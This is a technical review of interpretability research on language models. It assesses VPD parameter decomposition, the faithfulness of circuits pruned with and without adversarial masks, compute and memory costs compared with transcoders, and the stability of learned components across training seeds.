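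This circuit search needs a target word and a position, but no contrasting prompt. With only one prompt, the adversarial search for masks could exploit random interference. VPD's evaluation avoids this by using the same masking values across a whole batch. For the single-prompt case, Bushnaq and colleagues instead chose masks adversarially only for the candidate subcomponents and gave all others random masks.

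They also pruned the model without random or adversarial masks, using each subcomponent's importance directly as its mask. The remaining subcomponents then have to produce "her" only when everything else is off.

### Drawing the edges

The surviving subcomponents are the nodes of an attribution graph. If h is the number a subcomponent reads from its input and g is its new importance, the edge from a source s to a target t is:

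```
attribution(s → t)  =  ( ∂h_t / ∂h_s )*  ·  h_s  ·  g_s
```

The asterisk means that the gradient cannot flow through any subcomponent other than the source. Suppose raising h_s by 1 raises h_t by 0.5 directly and by another 0.6 through a third subcomponent. The ordinary derivative is 1.1, but with the indirect route blocked it is 0.5. If h_s is 4 and g_s is 1, the edge strength is 2. The indirect route appears in the graph as two edges, one into the third subcomponent and one out of it.

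### Two routes to "her"

Pruning left six subcomponents without adversarial masks and 150 with them. The six correspond almost exactly to the most strongly connected parts of the two main pathways in the larger graph.

The first pathway carries the information that the subject is female:

- At "princess", two subcomponents in the first layer's MLP respond to the word. The second of them is also active on female names and in some unrelated contexts, particularly scientific ones.
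- A value subcomponent in the fourth layer's attention picks up this information, and an output subcomponent writes it at "lost". When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the output subcomponent from the original model, its top prediction changed to "his".

In the larger graph, the fourth layer attends to "princess" through query and key subcomponents that are active on almost every token. This suggests that the model attends to "princess" because it routinely attends to the previous token, not because the word is a gendered noun.

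The second pathway starts at "lost". A subcomponent in the third layer's MLP detects verbs, and another then raises the probability of pronouns such as "her". The verb detector depends on context. In "I'd like to do something like this", it is important on the first "like" but not on the second.

The two graphs behave very differently once other subcomponents can be on:

| Target | Original model | Subcomponents kept | All others off | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
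|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "her" | 0.586 | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| "her" | 0.586 | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| "his" | 0.512 | 160 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

The last row is for "The prince lost his crown." Its graph shares 95 subcomponents, at the same positions, with the 150 in the graph for "her". These include the verb pathway but not the subcomponents that carry femaleness. Pruning without adversarial masks again left six subcomponents, which are less specific to gender. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with only the prince's six subcomponents, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model predicts "his" by default unless something contradicts it, which would also explain why it switched to "his" when the femaleness output was removed.

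Random masks would not have revealed the flaw in the six-part graph, since they gave "her" an even higher probability than the original model does. Pruning with random masks alone left 14 subcomponents, and adversarial masks still pushed the probability of "her" below 0.0005.

### Why small circuits can outscore the model

Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six subcomponents are enough to promote "her" but not to counteract the parts of the model that promote other words. For example, suppose that a few core parts raise the score of "her" relative to other words by 4, supporting parts raise it by 3, and opposing parts lower it by 5. In the full model, "her" leads by 2.

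| Marked as important | Lead with all others off | Lead in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Core parts | 4 | 4 − 5 = −1 |
| Core and supporting parts | 7 | 7 − 5 = 2 |
| All parts | 2 | 2 |

The core parts alone look better than the full model, but not when the opposing parts are on and the supporting parts are off. Pruning with adversarial masks therefore keeps the supporting parts as well as the core ones. It doesn't favour keeping the opposing parts, because marking them as important adds to the penalty without improving the worst case.

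If the real model works like this example, even the 150-part graph is biased towards parts that favour "her". ACDC similarly missed the negative name movers when it used the logit difference. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an alternative loss that compares all the model's predictions at the chosen position. Using that loss should keep the opposing parts in the graph, since removing them would make "her" too likely.

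The example also weakens one of their arguments that graphs pruned without adversarial masks are unfaithful, namely that these graphs often score much better than the original model. With everything else off, the 150-part graph gives "her" a probability of 1.000, which is even further from the original model's 0.586 than the small graph's 0.895. The loss rewards high probabilities in both cases, so a score above the original model's doesn't distinguish a good graph from a bad one.

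### Closing a bracket

In the second case study, the model assigns ">" a probability of 0.547 after "<u,v". Pruning without adversarial masks left 14 subcomponents, while pruning with them left 158.

In the smaller graph, information about "<" passes through the third layer's attention to the MLPs of the third and fourth layers. Two MLP subcomponents contribute most directly to ">". Removing them from the original model reduced the probability of ">" to 0.158 and 0.243 individually, and to 0.046 together. Other delimiters, such as ")", became more likely, so the model could still predict a closing delimiter but could no longer match it to the opening bracket.

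The larger graph adds an earlier step, in which the second layer's attention also brings information about "<" to "v". This information partly triggers a third-layer query for an opening delimiter. The two attention layers therefore work at least partly in sequence.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this step by removing the graph's second-layer attention outputs at "v":

| What they removed the outputs from | Probability of ">" afterwards |
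|---|---|
| The original model | 0.015 |
| The 158-part graph, all other subcomponents off | about 1.000 |
| The 158-part graph, adversarial masks | 0.021 |

The original model clearly depends on the outputs, but they appear unnecessary when everything else is turned off. With adversarial masks, the answer is nearly the same as the original model's.

### Are published circuits unfaithful?

Bushnaq and colleagues believe this problem probably affects any method that selects parts by masking the others without an adversarial test. They say much of the research on finding subnetworks uses such methods. They are particularly critical of methods that learn a mask for each part and then use it directly as the ablation, as their own second type of pruning does.

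The bracket experiment is the best evidence for this view because it removes parts from the original model, which is an ordinary ablation. Its result therefore doesn't depend on how strict an adversarial test should be. The route traced through the 14-part graph doesn't use the second layer's attention, yet the original model almost stops predicting ">" when that attention is removed. The small graph is therefore missing something important.

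The princess graph has a similar flaw. Its six subcomponents include no queries or keys, and without those an attention head spreads its attention evenly. With all other subcomponents off, the fourth layer should attend equally to "The", "princess" and "lost", whereas the original model uses previous-token attention to focus on "princess". The small graph produces the right word but moves the information differently from the original model.

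Different settings may explain part of the gap between 6 and 150, since the importance penalty was about 11 times as heavy for the smaller princess graph. The bracket graphs are a fairer comparison because the penalty was only twice as heavy for the smaller one. With that same heavier penalty, adversarial pruning for a related prediction, ">" right after "u", left 162 subcomponents. The choice of masks therefore seems to matter far more than the penalty.

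However, the small graph is more than a lookup table for one prompt. When Bushnaq and colleagues changed "princess" to "lady" and kept the same six subcomponents at the same positions, the model still predicted "her", again with a probability of 0.895. With random masks the probability was only 0.275, so the result on the new prompt is fragile.

The larger graph is also harder to use. Bushnaq and colleagues infer that all 150 subcomponents probably play some role, since pruning would otherwise have removed them, but they interpreted only the main pathways. The graph is also incomplete, because adversarial masks still lower "her" from 0.586 to 0.443. The search for those masks ran for only four steps, and a longer one might lower the figure further. Some of the 150 subcomponents may be in the graph only because the search that selected them exploited interference on this one prompt. The number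 of parts involved therefore depends partly on how strict the test should be, which is the unresolved question about VPD as a whole.

Bushnaq and colleagues did not rerun ACDC or any other published method, so the more general criticism is an extrapolation. Their simplified pruning differs from the classic searches in ways that could matter. It uses one prompt and switches parts off completely, whereas the search for the indirect-object circuit used many prompts and replaced activations with averages from similar sentences. A circuit tested against such averages has less to explain, so a small one isn't necessarily wrong.

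The most similar test of a published circuit is the completeness test that Wang and colleagues ran on theirs. The circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads but failed when they removed the most damaging set. The princess graph shows the same pattern, although Wang and colleagues removed heads from the circuit and not from the rest of the model.

A circuit found without adversarial tests can probably show which parts of a network are enough to produce a behaviour, but it does not show that the rest of the network plays no part. Researchers who want to claim this need stricter tests than most have used.

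### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and Wu (2026), of the research lab Transluce, question whether learned parts are necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they argue that a model's own MLP neurons give circuits as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoders. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour.

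Earlier comparisons may have underrated neurons by measuring the MLP's output instead of its activations. A blog post on the paper, *Literature Review*, attributes the result to using activations and to using the newer attribution method RelP. Each activation has passed through its own nonlinear function, so a single neuron is a natural unit. The output sums all the neurons' contributions, so its individual numbers don't correspond to neurons. Working with neurons also avoids the compute and approximation errors involved in training a dictionary.

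This fits with Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding that transcoders mostly follow an MLP's computation through latents that copy its neurons. But it doesn't show that neurons are better than VPD's subcomponents. The figures of 100 neurons and 150 subcomponents come from different models and tasks, and the 150 include attention as well as MLPs. The neurons in a sparse circuit can also each do several jobs. Controlling the behaviour is a test of sufficiency, which the six-part princess graph also passed.

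Bushnaq and colleagues respond only briefly, saying in a parenthesis that the neuron basis may be more economical than people thought. Their own comparisons are with transcoders. A direct test would prune the neurons and the subcomponents of the same model for the same predictions, with adversarial masks in both cases.

Another option is to train models whose neurons are easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained with most of their weights set to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. Pruning these models for simple hand-crafted tasks often leaves neurons that match natural concepts, with a few connections that are easy to interpret. However, sparser weights make a model less capable, and the approach can't explain existing ordinary models. The pruning also replaces removed nodes with their average activations, so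 here too, the removed parts might matter.

### From attributions to an algorithm

Even a complete attribution graph would not fully explain how the model predicts "her". Bushnaq and colleagues point out that nobody can compute the model's output from the graph alone. An edge measures how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on one prompt, but it doesn't specify the rule that connects them.

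Suppose a source has a value of 2. One target computes ReLU(s − 1), and another simply copies s. Both have a slope of 1 at that point, so both edges have a strength of 1 × 2 = 2:

| | Attribution when s is 2 | Value when s is 2 | Value when s is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(s − 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| s | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

A researcher who saw only the attributions could not tell the two targets apart or predict what either would do on another prompt.

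The edges in a transcoder's attribution graph are more exact in one respect, because they add up to each latent's input. Edges between subcomponents can pass through the original model's neurons and attention, where a slope only estimates the effect. But the subcomponent graph, unlike the transcoder graph, includes the queries and keys, so it can help explain why the model attended to "princess".

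To turn the graph into an algorithm, researchers would have to replace each edge with the function it stands for. Bushnaq and colleagues expect this to be fairly easy for subcomponents in the query, key and value matrices and in the first MLP matrix, because their inputs are almost linear combinations of earlier subcomponents' outputs. It is harder for attention outputs and the second MLP matrix, because each subcomponent there depends on many neurons or attention heads, and each neuron may combine the effects of many earlier subcomponents nonlinearly.

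Bushnaq and colleagues have a theoretical reason to hope that these combinations are manageable. If one MLP both looks up the city of the Eiffel Tower and adds months of the year, interactions between the two circuits would cause errors, so training should keep the circuits separate. They also made a rough measurement for pairs of subcomponents that feed the same MLP neurons, multiplying how strongly both connect to the same neurons by how often both are active and important at the same token. The early results suggest that the interactions may be simpler than in the worst case, but they say the evidence is far from definitive.

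## What a full decomposition costs

To find the circuit for "her", Bushnaq and colleagues trained new importances for 2,000 steps on one six-token sentence. Training the subcomponents they started from had taken 400,000 steps and 13 billion tokens of text. Their training details list steps, batch sizes and dimensions but no hardware or hours, so readers can only estimate how much compute that longer run used.

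### Memory

Attribution-based decomposition takes the most memory, because each component is as large as the whole network. For a network with 67 million parameters, 1,000 components contain 67 billion numbers, which take up 268 gigabytes at four bytes each. Training needs about four times as much, or over a terabyte, because the usual algorithm, Adam, also stores a gradient and two running averages for every number. A language model may well have far more than 1,000 mechanisms.

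Deciding which components matter also takes a lot of computation. The method runs one backward pass per output, and the four-layer language model has 50,277 outputs for each prediction, one for every token in its vocabulary. Ordinary training needs one backward pass for a whole batch of text. Braun and colleagues suggest in a footnote that random sampling might reduce the number to one, but the components would still take up as much memory.

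Rank-one pieces solve the memory problem. A rank-one piece of a 768-by-3,072 matrix has 3,840 numbers, while the full matrix has 2,359,296 weights, about 614 times as many. The saving grows with the matrix. If both sides are ten times as long, the matrix has 100 times as many weights, but a piece has only ten times as many numbers.

VPD uses up part of this saving by training a great many pieces. Its 38,912 subcomponents contain about 121 million numbers, or 4.3 times as many as the weights they decompose. The network that predicts their importances is larger still. Leaving out its biases, its size in millions of weights is:

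```
input layer             27,648 × 2,048                           =   56.6
8 transformer layers    8 × (4 × 2,048²  +  2 × 2,048 × 8,192)   =  402.7
output layer            2,048 × 38,912                           =   79.7
total                                                            =  539.0
```

The importance network is therefore eight times as large as the model it helps to explain, and 19 times as large as the part of the model that VPD decomposes. The adversarial search uses even more numbers, about 1.28 billion, because it keeps a separate value for every subcomponent and remainder at each of the batch's 64 × 512 token positions. Including the extra values Adam stores, the total is roughly 31 gigabytes before counting activations, which fits on one large GPU.

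Memory could become a problem again for bigger models. If the importance network grew in proportion to the model, it would stay 19 times as large as the decomposed weights, so decomposing eight billion weights would require an importance network of about 150 billion. Bushnaq and colleagues usually make this network between half and twice as deep as the target model, and here they made it twice as deep. At half the depth, it would still be about eight times as large as the decomposed weights.

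### Computation

A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and a full backward pass takes about four more. By this count, which ignores the cost of comparing tokens in attention, the decomposition took over four times as much computation as training the model:

| | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training the original model | 52.4 billion | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ |
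| Decomposing it: importance network | 13.1 billion | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Decomposing it: one random and three adversarial runs per step | 13.1 billion | 4.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Decomposing it: the original model's outputs | 13.1 billion | 0.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Decomposition, total | | 9.3 × 10¹⁹ |

If the ratio of decomposition compute to training compute stayed the same, decomposing a frontier model would take more compute than training it. The ratio could fall if larger models don't need proportionally more text for their decomposition. It could also rise, because Bushnaq and colleagues expect deeper models to need more steps of adversarial search.

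The total also covers only one successful run and excludes the tuning that a new model needs. Trying every combination of three values for the three most sensitive settings would take 27 runs, though researchers could stop most of them early.

All this computation still produces an imperfect copy of the model. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the subcomponents VPD marked as important, the model predicted text about as well as the original had 8% to 12% of the way through its training.

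### What transcoders cost

A cross-layer transcoder needs no importance network, but it needs many more decoder vectors than a set of per-layer transcoders. With L layers, n latents per layer and a residual stream of d numbers, the sizes are:

```
encoders                 =  n · d · L
per-layer decoders       =  n · d · L
cross-layer decoders     =  n · d · L(L + 1) / 2
```

Since each latent writes to its own layer and all later ones, decoder size grows roughly with the square of the number of layers:

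| Layers | Per-layer decoder blocks | Cross-layer decoder blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 18 | 18 | 171 |
| 100 | 100 | 5,050 |

Researchers can limit this growth by giving each layer fewer latents. If the total number of latents stays fixed, decoder size grows only in proportion to the number of layers, but the decoders are still large. If Ameisen and colleagues spread the 10 million latents for their 18-layer model evenly over the layers, each latent would have one encoder vector and an average of 9.5 decoder vectors. The transcoder would then have about 81 billion weights, even with a residual stream of 768 numbers. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had three times as many latents and trained on somewhat more text than VPD did.

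Training transcoders takes much less computation than running VPD on the same small model. Bushnaq and colleagues trained their comparison transcoders on 500 million tokens, while VPD used 26 times as many. If their largest cross-layer transcoder had about 32,000 latents in each layer, it had about 350 million weights and took roughly 1% of VPD's computation to train.

This matters for one of their main results, that VPD predicts text better than transcoders when both use the same number of active parts and each is trained on its standard objective. VPD's clear advantage disappeared when they trained the transcoders on VPD's objective. Since VPD used far more computation, the comparison doesn't show which method gives a better decomposition for the same amount of computation. More training might not have helped the transcoders, though, since they may have stopped improving well before 500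 million tokens.

### When a decomposition pays for itself

A targeted search takes far less compute. On a GPU that performs 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the VPD run would take about 258 hours, enough time for about 1,900 of ACDC's eight-minute searches on GPT-2 small. This comparison understates the difference, because ACDC had about 32,000 edges to test in GPT-2 small, while the four-layer model has only 927 when counted the same way.

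VPD takes more computation than edge attribution patching (EAP), no matter how many circuits it is used to find. Running EAP on 1,000 pairs of 20-token prompts would take about 10¹³ operations on the four-layer model. Pruning the finished decomposition for the princess sentence takes about five times as many, because it repeats the adversarial search at each of its 2,000 steps. The two searches give different kinds of circuit, so the one that takes less computation isn't necessarily the better choice.

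A full decomposition could still pay off by saving researchers' time. The number of tasks it takes to break even is:

```
tasks  =  cost of the decomposition  /  ( cost of a search from scratch

−  cost of a search using the decomposition )
```

Suppose tuning takes the equivalent of ten full runs, 20 GPU-hours cost as much as one hour of a researcher's time, and researchers spend 300 hours on tuning and checking. The decomposition then costs as much as about 430 hours of a researcher's time.

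| Researcher-hours saved per task | Tasks needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 10 | 43 |
| 2 | 215 |
| 0.5 | 860 |
| None | Never |

These inputs are guesses, and the answer depends most on the time saved per task, for which there is little evidence. A search from scratch requires someone to choose prompts and work out what each head does. A decomposition's parts are already labeled, but if a graph of about 150 subcomponents takes longer to understand than a circuit of heads, using the decomposition adds time to every task.

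Labelling subcomponents no longer requires much human work. Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, label the 10,000 subcomponents that were active most often. For each one, the model read up to 30 text examples, each 41 tokens long, and wrote a label of about eight words. A person who spent five minutes on each subcomponent would need 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks.

Sharing a decomposition spreads the work of training it across projects. The hackathon project *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* reused the published decomposition instead of training a new one. Many groups could share a decomposition of a widely studied open model. A developer who replaces its models every few months would have less time to benefit from each decomposition, unless much of it carried over to the next model.

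The calculation also leaves out the main reason for wanting an inventory, which is to find mechanisms that nobody thought to look for. Targeted searches don't offer this no matter how many are run, so a developer might reasonably choose a full decomposition even if targeted searches would always take fewer resources on known tasks.

### Paying less for less coverage

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model for only a subset of its data. They expect this to take less compute but say it would not find all the model's subcomponents. Vigouroux and Sharkey's decomposition for web-styling code had about 16% as many subcomponents as are in use in the full decomposition.

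Using fewer subcomponents does not necessarily reduce computation proportionally. Suppose VPD started with twice as many subcomponents as it needed for this slice. Halving the number would shrink the output layer of the importance network but not its eight transformer layers, so total computation on the same number of tokens would fall by a little over a third. Decomposing two slices separately would then take more computation than decomposing the whole model once. Larger reductions have to come from training on less text or using a smaller importance network, both of which seem possible for a narrow slice.

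Decomposing a slice can also fail to separate mechanisms that are always active together in web-styling code but not elsewhere. A subcomponent that never matters on the slice may matter on other text, so the result can't support a claim about what the whole model does or doesn't contain.

Bushnaq and colleagues also propose decomposing only the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. This would suit a developer who wants to know what fine-tuning added, but it would not explain the mechanisms the model already had.

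Other proposals try to reduce the compute needed for training without narrowing the data. guydar's blog post *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc* suggests starting from the original weights instead of random numbers. For an MLP, this means copying each neuron several times, scaling the copies down so that they add up to the original, and adding a little noise so that they can develop differently. guydar compares this to a trick for sparse autoencoders that sped up training by about 10%, and says that none of the post's own ideas have been tested. One risk is that the parts would stay close to the neurons they started from, which these methods are supposed to improve on.

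*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* rewrites each matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. This product is a sum of rank-one pieces, which resemble VPD's subcomponents. The released code includes settings for all 48 main matrices of GPT-2 small, which together have about 85 million weights, three times as many as VPD decomposed. However, a piece with few nonzero weights may still be active on most inputs, so sparse matrices alone don't ensure that each input needs only a few pieces.

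### The distance to frontier models

In their announcement of VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". They are more cautious in their paper, where they describe the 67-million-parameter model as still small.

Leading developers rarely publish the sizes of their models, but the largest networks have trillions of parameters. If the importance network grew in proportion, a model with one trillion parameters, about 15,000 times 67 million, would need another 8 to 19 trillion weights just to predict which subcomponents matter. The claim that VPD is nearly ready therefore seems premature for frontier models, at least until someone shows that a much smaller importance network is enough.

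The other approaches have been applied to larger models. Researchers have run targeted searches on Llama-3.1-8B, about 120 times the size of the model VPD decomposed, and trained cross-layer transcoders on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. Bushnaq and colleagues also cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents for GPT-4, but it covers only one layer. Replacing that layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction reduced GPT-4's performance to that of a model trained with about 10% as much computation.

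## Whether repeated runs find the same components

A claim such as "no part of this network does X" depends on which parts the method found. If a second run of the same method gives a different list, a researcher who found nothing dangerous in the first list can't assume the second is harmless too. After each run, researchers would also have to redo any labels, edits and circuits that refer to particular components.

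Agreement between runs can give a rough estimate of coverage. Suppose a network has 100 mechanisms and each run finds a random 60 of them. Two runs then share 36 on average, which is 60% of either list, the same as the coverage. But this only works if all mechanisms are equally easy to find and both lists contain only real ones. If every run finds only the 50 easiest mechanisms, the lists agree completely even though coverage is 50%. The estimate can also be too low, because two runs may describe the same mechanism in different ways.

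Two runs can produce different lists of components if they use different random seeds, hyperparameters or dictionary sizes. The seed sets the components' starting values. Hyperparameters include the weight on each penalty, and dictionary size is the number of components available to the method. The researcher chooses both, but dictionary size affects the results differently from the hyperparameters.

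### Sensitivity to settings

Attribution-based decomposition is the most fragile of the weight-based methods. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reports that the method recovers the known mechanisms of toy networks only within a very narrow range of hyperparameters. This is partly because the method trains only the components it selects for each input, so small early differences between components can grow.

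SPD has no such selection step, and its developers say the weight on its importance penalty needs much less precise tuning than APD's k. They argue that any positive weight, however small, would make the desired decomposition the best solution if training were noiseless, arithmetic were exact and unused mechanisms had no effect on the output. Real training meets none of these conditions, so the weight still needs tuning.

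On the network that computes 100 functions, SPD split the rank-50 output matrix into about 100 pieces when the weight was too high. Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire later found that this spurious splitting was mostly due to the slight slope in SPD's importances for raw predictions below 0. A raw prediction of −2 became an importance of −0.02, so the ablation mask could also fall to −0.02. A negative mask subtracts a little of what the subcomponent normally adds instead of removing the subcomponent's contribution.

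VPD sets such importances to exactly 0. During training, it still passes back 1% of the gradient, as if the slope were there, but only when this would raise the prediction. If the gradient could also lower the prediction, predictions could drift further below 0. This change largely removed the spurious splitting. The splitting therefore came mostly from a flaw in the implementation, although it had looked like an effect of the penalty.

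VPD is also sensitive to its settings. Too heavy an importance penalty makes the decomposition collapse and reconstruct the model poorly, while too light a penalty leaves too many subcomponents active at once. A researcher can notice both problems without knowing the correct decomposition. The frequency penalty is harder to set because it also influences how finely VPD divides the network, and a finer and a coarser decomposition could both score acceptably.

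### Feature splitting

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones, which may not capture anything new. In the extreme case, a transcoder could memorise the data by giving every training example its own latent.

Splitting can also leave gaps in the broad latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a dictionary with one latent for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". The broad latent may then fail to activate on "lion".

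Bushnaq and colleagues argue that VPD resists splitting because unimportant subcomponents must be removable in any combination. APD's requirement that components sum to the weights would not prevent splitting in VPD, because VPD's remainder can correct any sum. Suppose VPD split the layer that copies a two-dimensional input into eight full-strength subcomponents in evenly spaced directions, and marked only one as important for each input. With all eight on and the remainder off, the output would be four times too large, which the reconstruction losses would penalise.

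The researchers tested the argument by training VPD with half, one, two and four times the main run's 38,912 subcomponents. About 6,500 to 7,000 were alive in each run, and sparsity and reconstruction stayed roughly constant. By contrast, transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents used nearly all their latents. They report the same pattern for VPD or SPD in every other model they have decomposed, including toy networks and a small language model trained on simple stories.

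This count of live subcomponents isn't comparable with the 9,972 reported for the main run. The capacity test counts a subcomponent as alive if it activates at least once per million tokens, whereas the main count requires an average importance above one millionth. These thresholds don't obviously explain the gap. Importance never exceeds 1, so any subcomponent that meets the main threshold must be active on more than one token in a million, and the main count should be the lower of the two. The gap may arise because the capacity test ignores very small importances, or because it covers only the MLP matrices, since those are what transcoders replace.

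Subcomponents can also differ between runs even when their count is stable. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the output directions of parts across dictionaries of different sizes, and counted two parts as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was above 0.5. They found that 57.0% of the small per-layer transcoder's latents had more than one match in the large transcoder. For VPD, only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest run had more than one match in the largest.

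The figure for transcoders is good evidence of splitting, but the figure for VPD is ambiguous because a subcomponent with no match also counts as not having split. Some VPD subcomponents may well have no match, since the average best match between two VPD runs that differ only in their seed is slightly below 0.5.

### The same number of parts, pointing elsewhere

To compare seeds, Bushnaq and colleagues trained five VPD decompositions and five transcoders of each kind. For each part in one run, they found the part in another run with the highest cosine similarity, then averaged these similarities. An average of 1 means every part reappears exactly.

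| What they compared | Trained to match | Average best similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder latents | Each MLP's output | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder latents | Each MLP's output | 0.61 |
| Directions that VPD subcomponents read | The model's output | 0.52 |
| Directions that VPD subcomponents write | The model's output | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoder latents | The model's output | 0.44 |
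| Cross-layer transcoder latents | The model's output | 0.35 |
| Whole VPD subcomponents | The model's output | 0.28 |

Before training, the VPD scores were 0.13 for single directions and 0.01 for whole subcomponents, so the runs agree far more than expected by chance, but they are still far from finding the same components. Whole subcomponents score lower because both of their directions have to match. The similarity of two rank-one matrices is the similarity of their read directions multiplied by the similarity of their write directions, so if both are 0.5, the matrices have a similarity of 0.25.

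Transcoders trained in the usual way, to match each MLP's output, are clearly more reproducible than VPD. This advantage disappears when they are trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, which suggests that much of the instability comes from the training target. Many different internal computations can produce the same final output, so training on it constrains the components less than training on each MLP's output does. The transcoders here were also small, with about 4,000 latents, and larger dictionaries tend to be less consistent across runs.

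An average also doesn't show how the agreement is distributed. A score of 0.5 could mean that half the directions reappear exactly and the rest have no counterpart, or that every direction reappears rotated by 60 degrees. In the first case, a researcher could keep the reproducible half and trust it more.

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much these scores matter. They point out that neural networks are highly degenerate, meaning that many settings of the weights work equally well, and suggest that there may be a space of equally faithful decompositions rather than one correct one. All else being equal, they would like runs to agree, but they care more about mechanistic faithfulness.

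Agreement between runs isn't enough to show that the components are correct, because a method with a consistent bias would make the same mistake every time. Disagreement doesn't prove that either run's components are wrong, since several circuits can fit one network equally well. But if many decompositions are equally faithful, they should at least predict the same effects when someone edits the network. Comparing those predictions across runs would test this directly, whether or not the individual directions matched.

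### Dictionaries that differ only in their seed

Researchers have studied the effect of random seeds most thoroughly in sparse autoencoders. One early paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), reported that its training runs were robust across two seeds.

Paulo and Belrose found much less agreement in larger dictionaries. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on one MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same data in the same order. They paired latents across the two autoencoders to maximize average similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the two encoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder vectors did too. Only 42% of latents were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, 30% were shared.

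Adding more runs slowly reduced the share of latents found in only one run. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical run still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its closest counterpart in a second run responded to fragments inside longer words. A researcher with only the second run might have missed the citation pattern.

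Agreement between runs fell as the dictionary grew or as more latents could be active at once, and rose with longer training. Agreement was higher for autoencoders that use a ReLU and a penalty on activation size than for those that use TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each individual latent comes back. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs had a decoder vector with a similarity of 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5% did. They also tested other types of autoencoder:

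| Type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a size penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The ReLU version is the most stable but reconstructs the activations less accurately. JumpReLU matches the accuracy of the second TopK version with a third as many unstable latents, although it needs more active latents per token. Even after training on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the TopK latents remained unstable.

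The unstable latents matter less on average. They were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and removing four times as many of them did less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing the stable ones. Their automatic descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Instability is therefore less of a problem for explaining most of what a model does than for finding rare dangerous mechanisms, because latents that seldom activate are the least likely to reappear in another run.

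Gerasimov and colleagues also showed that comparing seeds can reveal a failure that automatic interpretation misses. They trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Few of the latents were stable across seeds, yet automatic interpretation could still give many of the latents high scores.

### Different directions in the same space

Two runs can find completely different directions whose rank-one pieces still add up to exactly the same matrix. In the layer that copies a two-dimensional input, for example, one run might use the horizontal and vertical directions and another might use the two diagonals. The highest cosine similarity between the two runs is then only 0.71 for single directions and 0.5 for rank-one pieces.

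The effect grows with the number of dimensions. If two SPD runs split the 100-function network's rank-50 output matrix along random perpendicular directions in the same 50-dimensional space, the average best similarity would be about 0.35. Comparing single directions would make this decomposition look very unstable, even though the whole mechanism had not changed.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data. They built 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in the same two-dimensional plane. Autoencoders found the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each run learned different directions within it.

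They found signs of the same thing in GPT-2, where the unstable latents in one run span nearly the same space as those in other runs. This overlap is less striking because the space is large. Its effective dimension is about 60% of the layer's 768 dimensions, and even a random space of that size would contain about 60% of the variance of evenly spread vectors. They don't claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

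Pooling several runs is a practical way to get more consistent components. Researchers collected latents from separately trained autoencoders, removed near-duplicates and used the latents most likely to reappear to initialize a new autoencoder. After brief further training, the new autoencoder was more stable than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much variance. The same approach would take a lot of compute for VPD, since each additional run repeats the whole decomposition. Selecting the most reproducible components could also discard rare mechanisms that only some runs find.

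### Grouping the pieces

If runs differ mainly in how they divide up the same mechanisms, grouping subcomponents into whole components should make them agree. VPD's grouping step uses the same description-length accounting as APD. It looks for the grouping with the lowest cost:

```
cost  =  Σ over groups i of  s_i · ( log₂ k  +  α · rank_i )
```

Here k is the number of groups, s_i is the number of tokens on which group i is important, and rank_i is the number of subcomponents in it. The algorithm works as follows:

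1. Round every importance above 0.01 up to 1 and the rest down to 0. Put each subcomponent in its own group.
2. Calculate how merging each pair of groups would change the cost. A merged group counts as important whenever any of its members is.
3. Pick one merger at random, strongly favouring those with the lowest cost.
4. Repeat until only one group is left, then return to the point where further mergers began to increase the cost.

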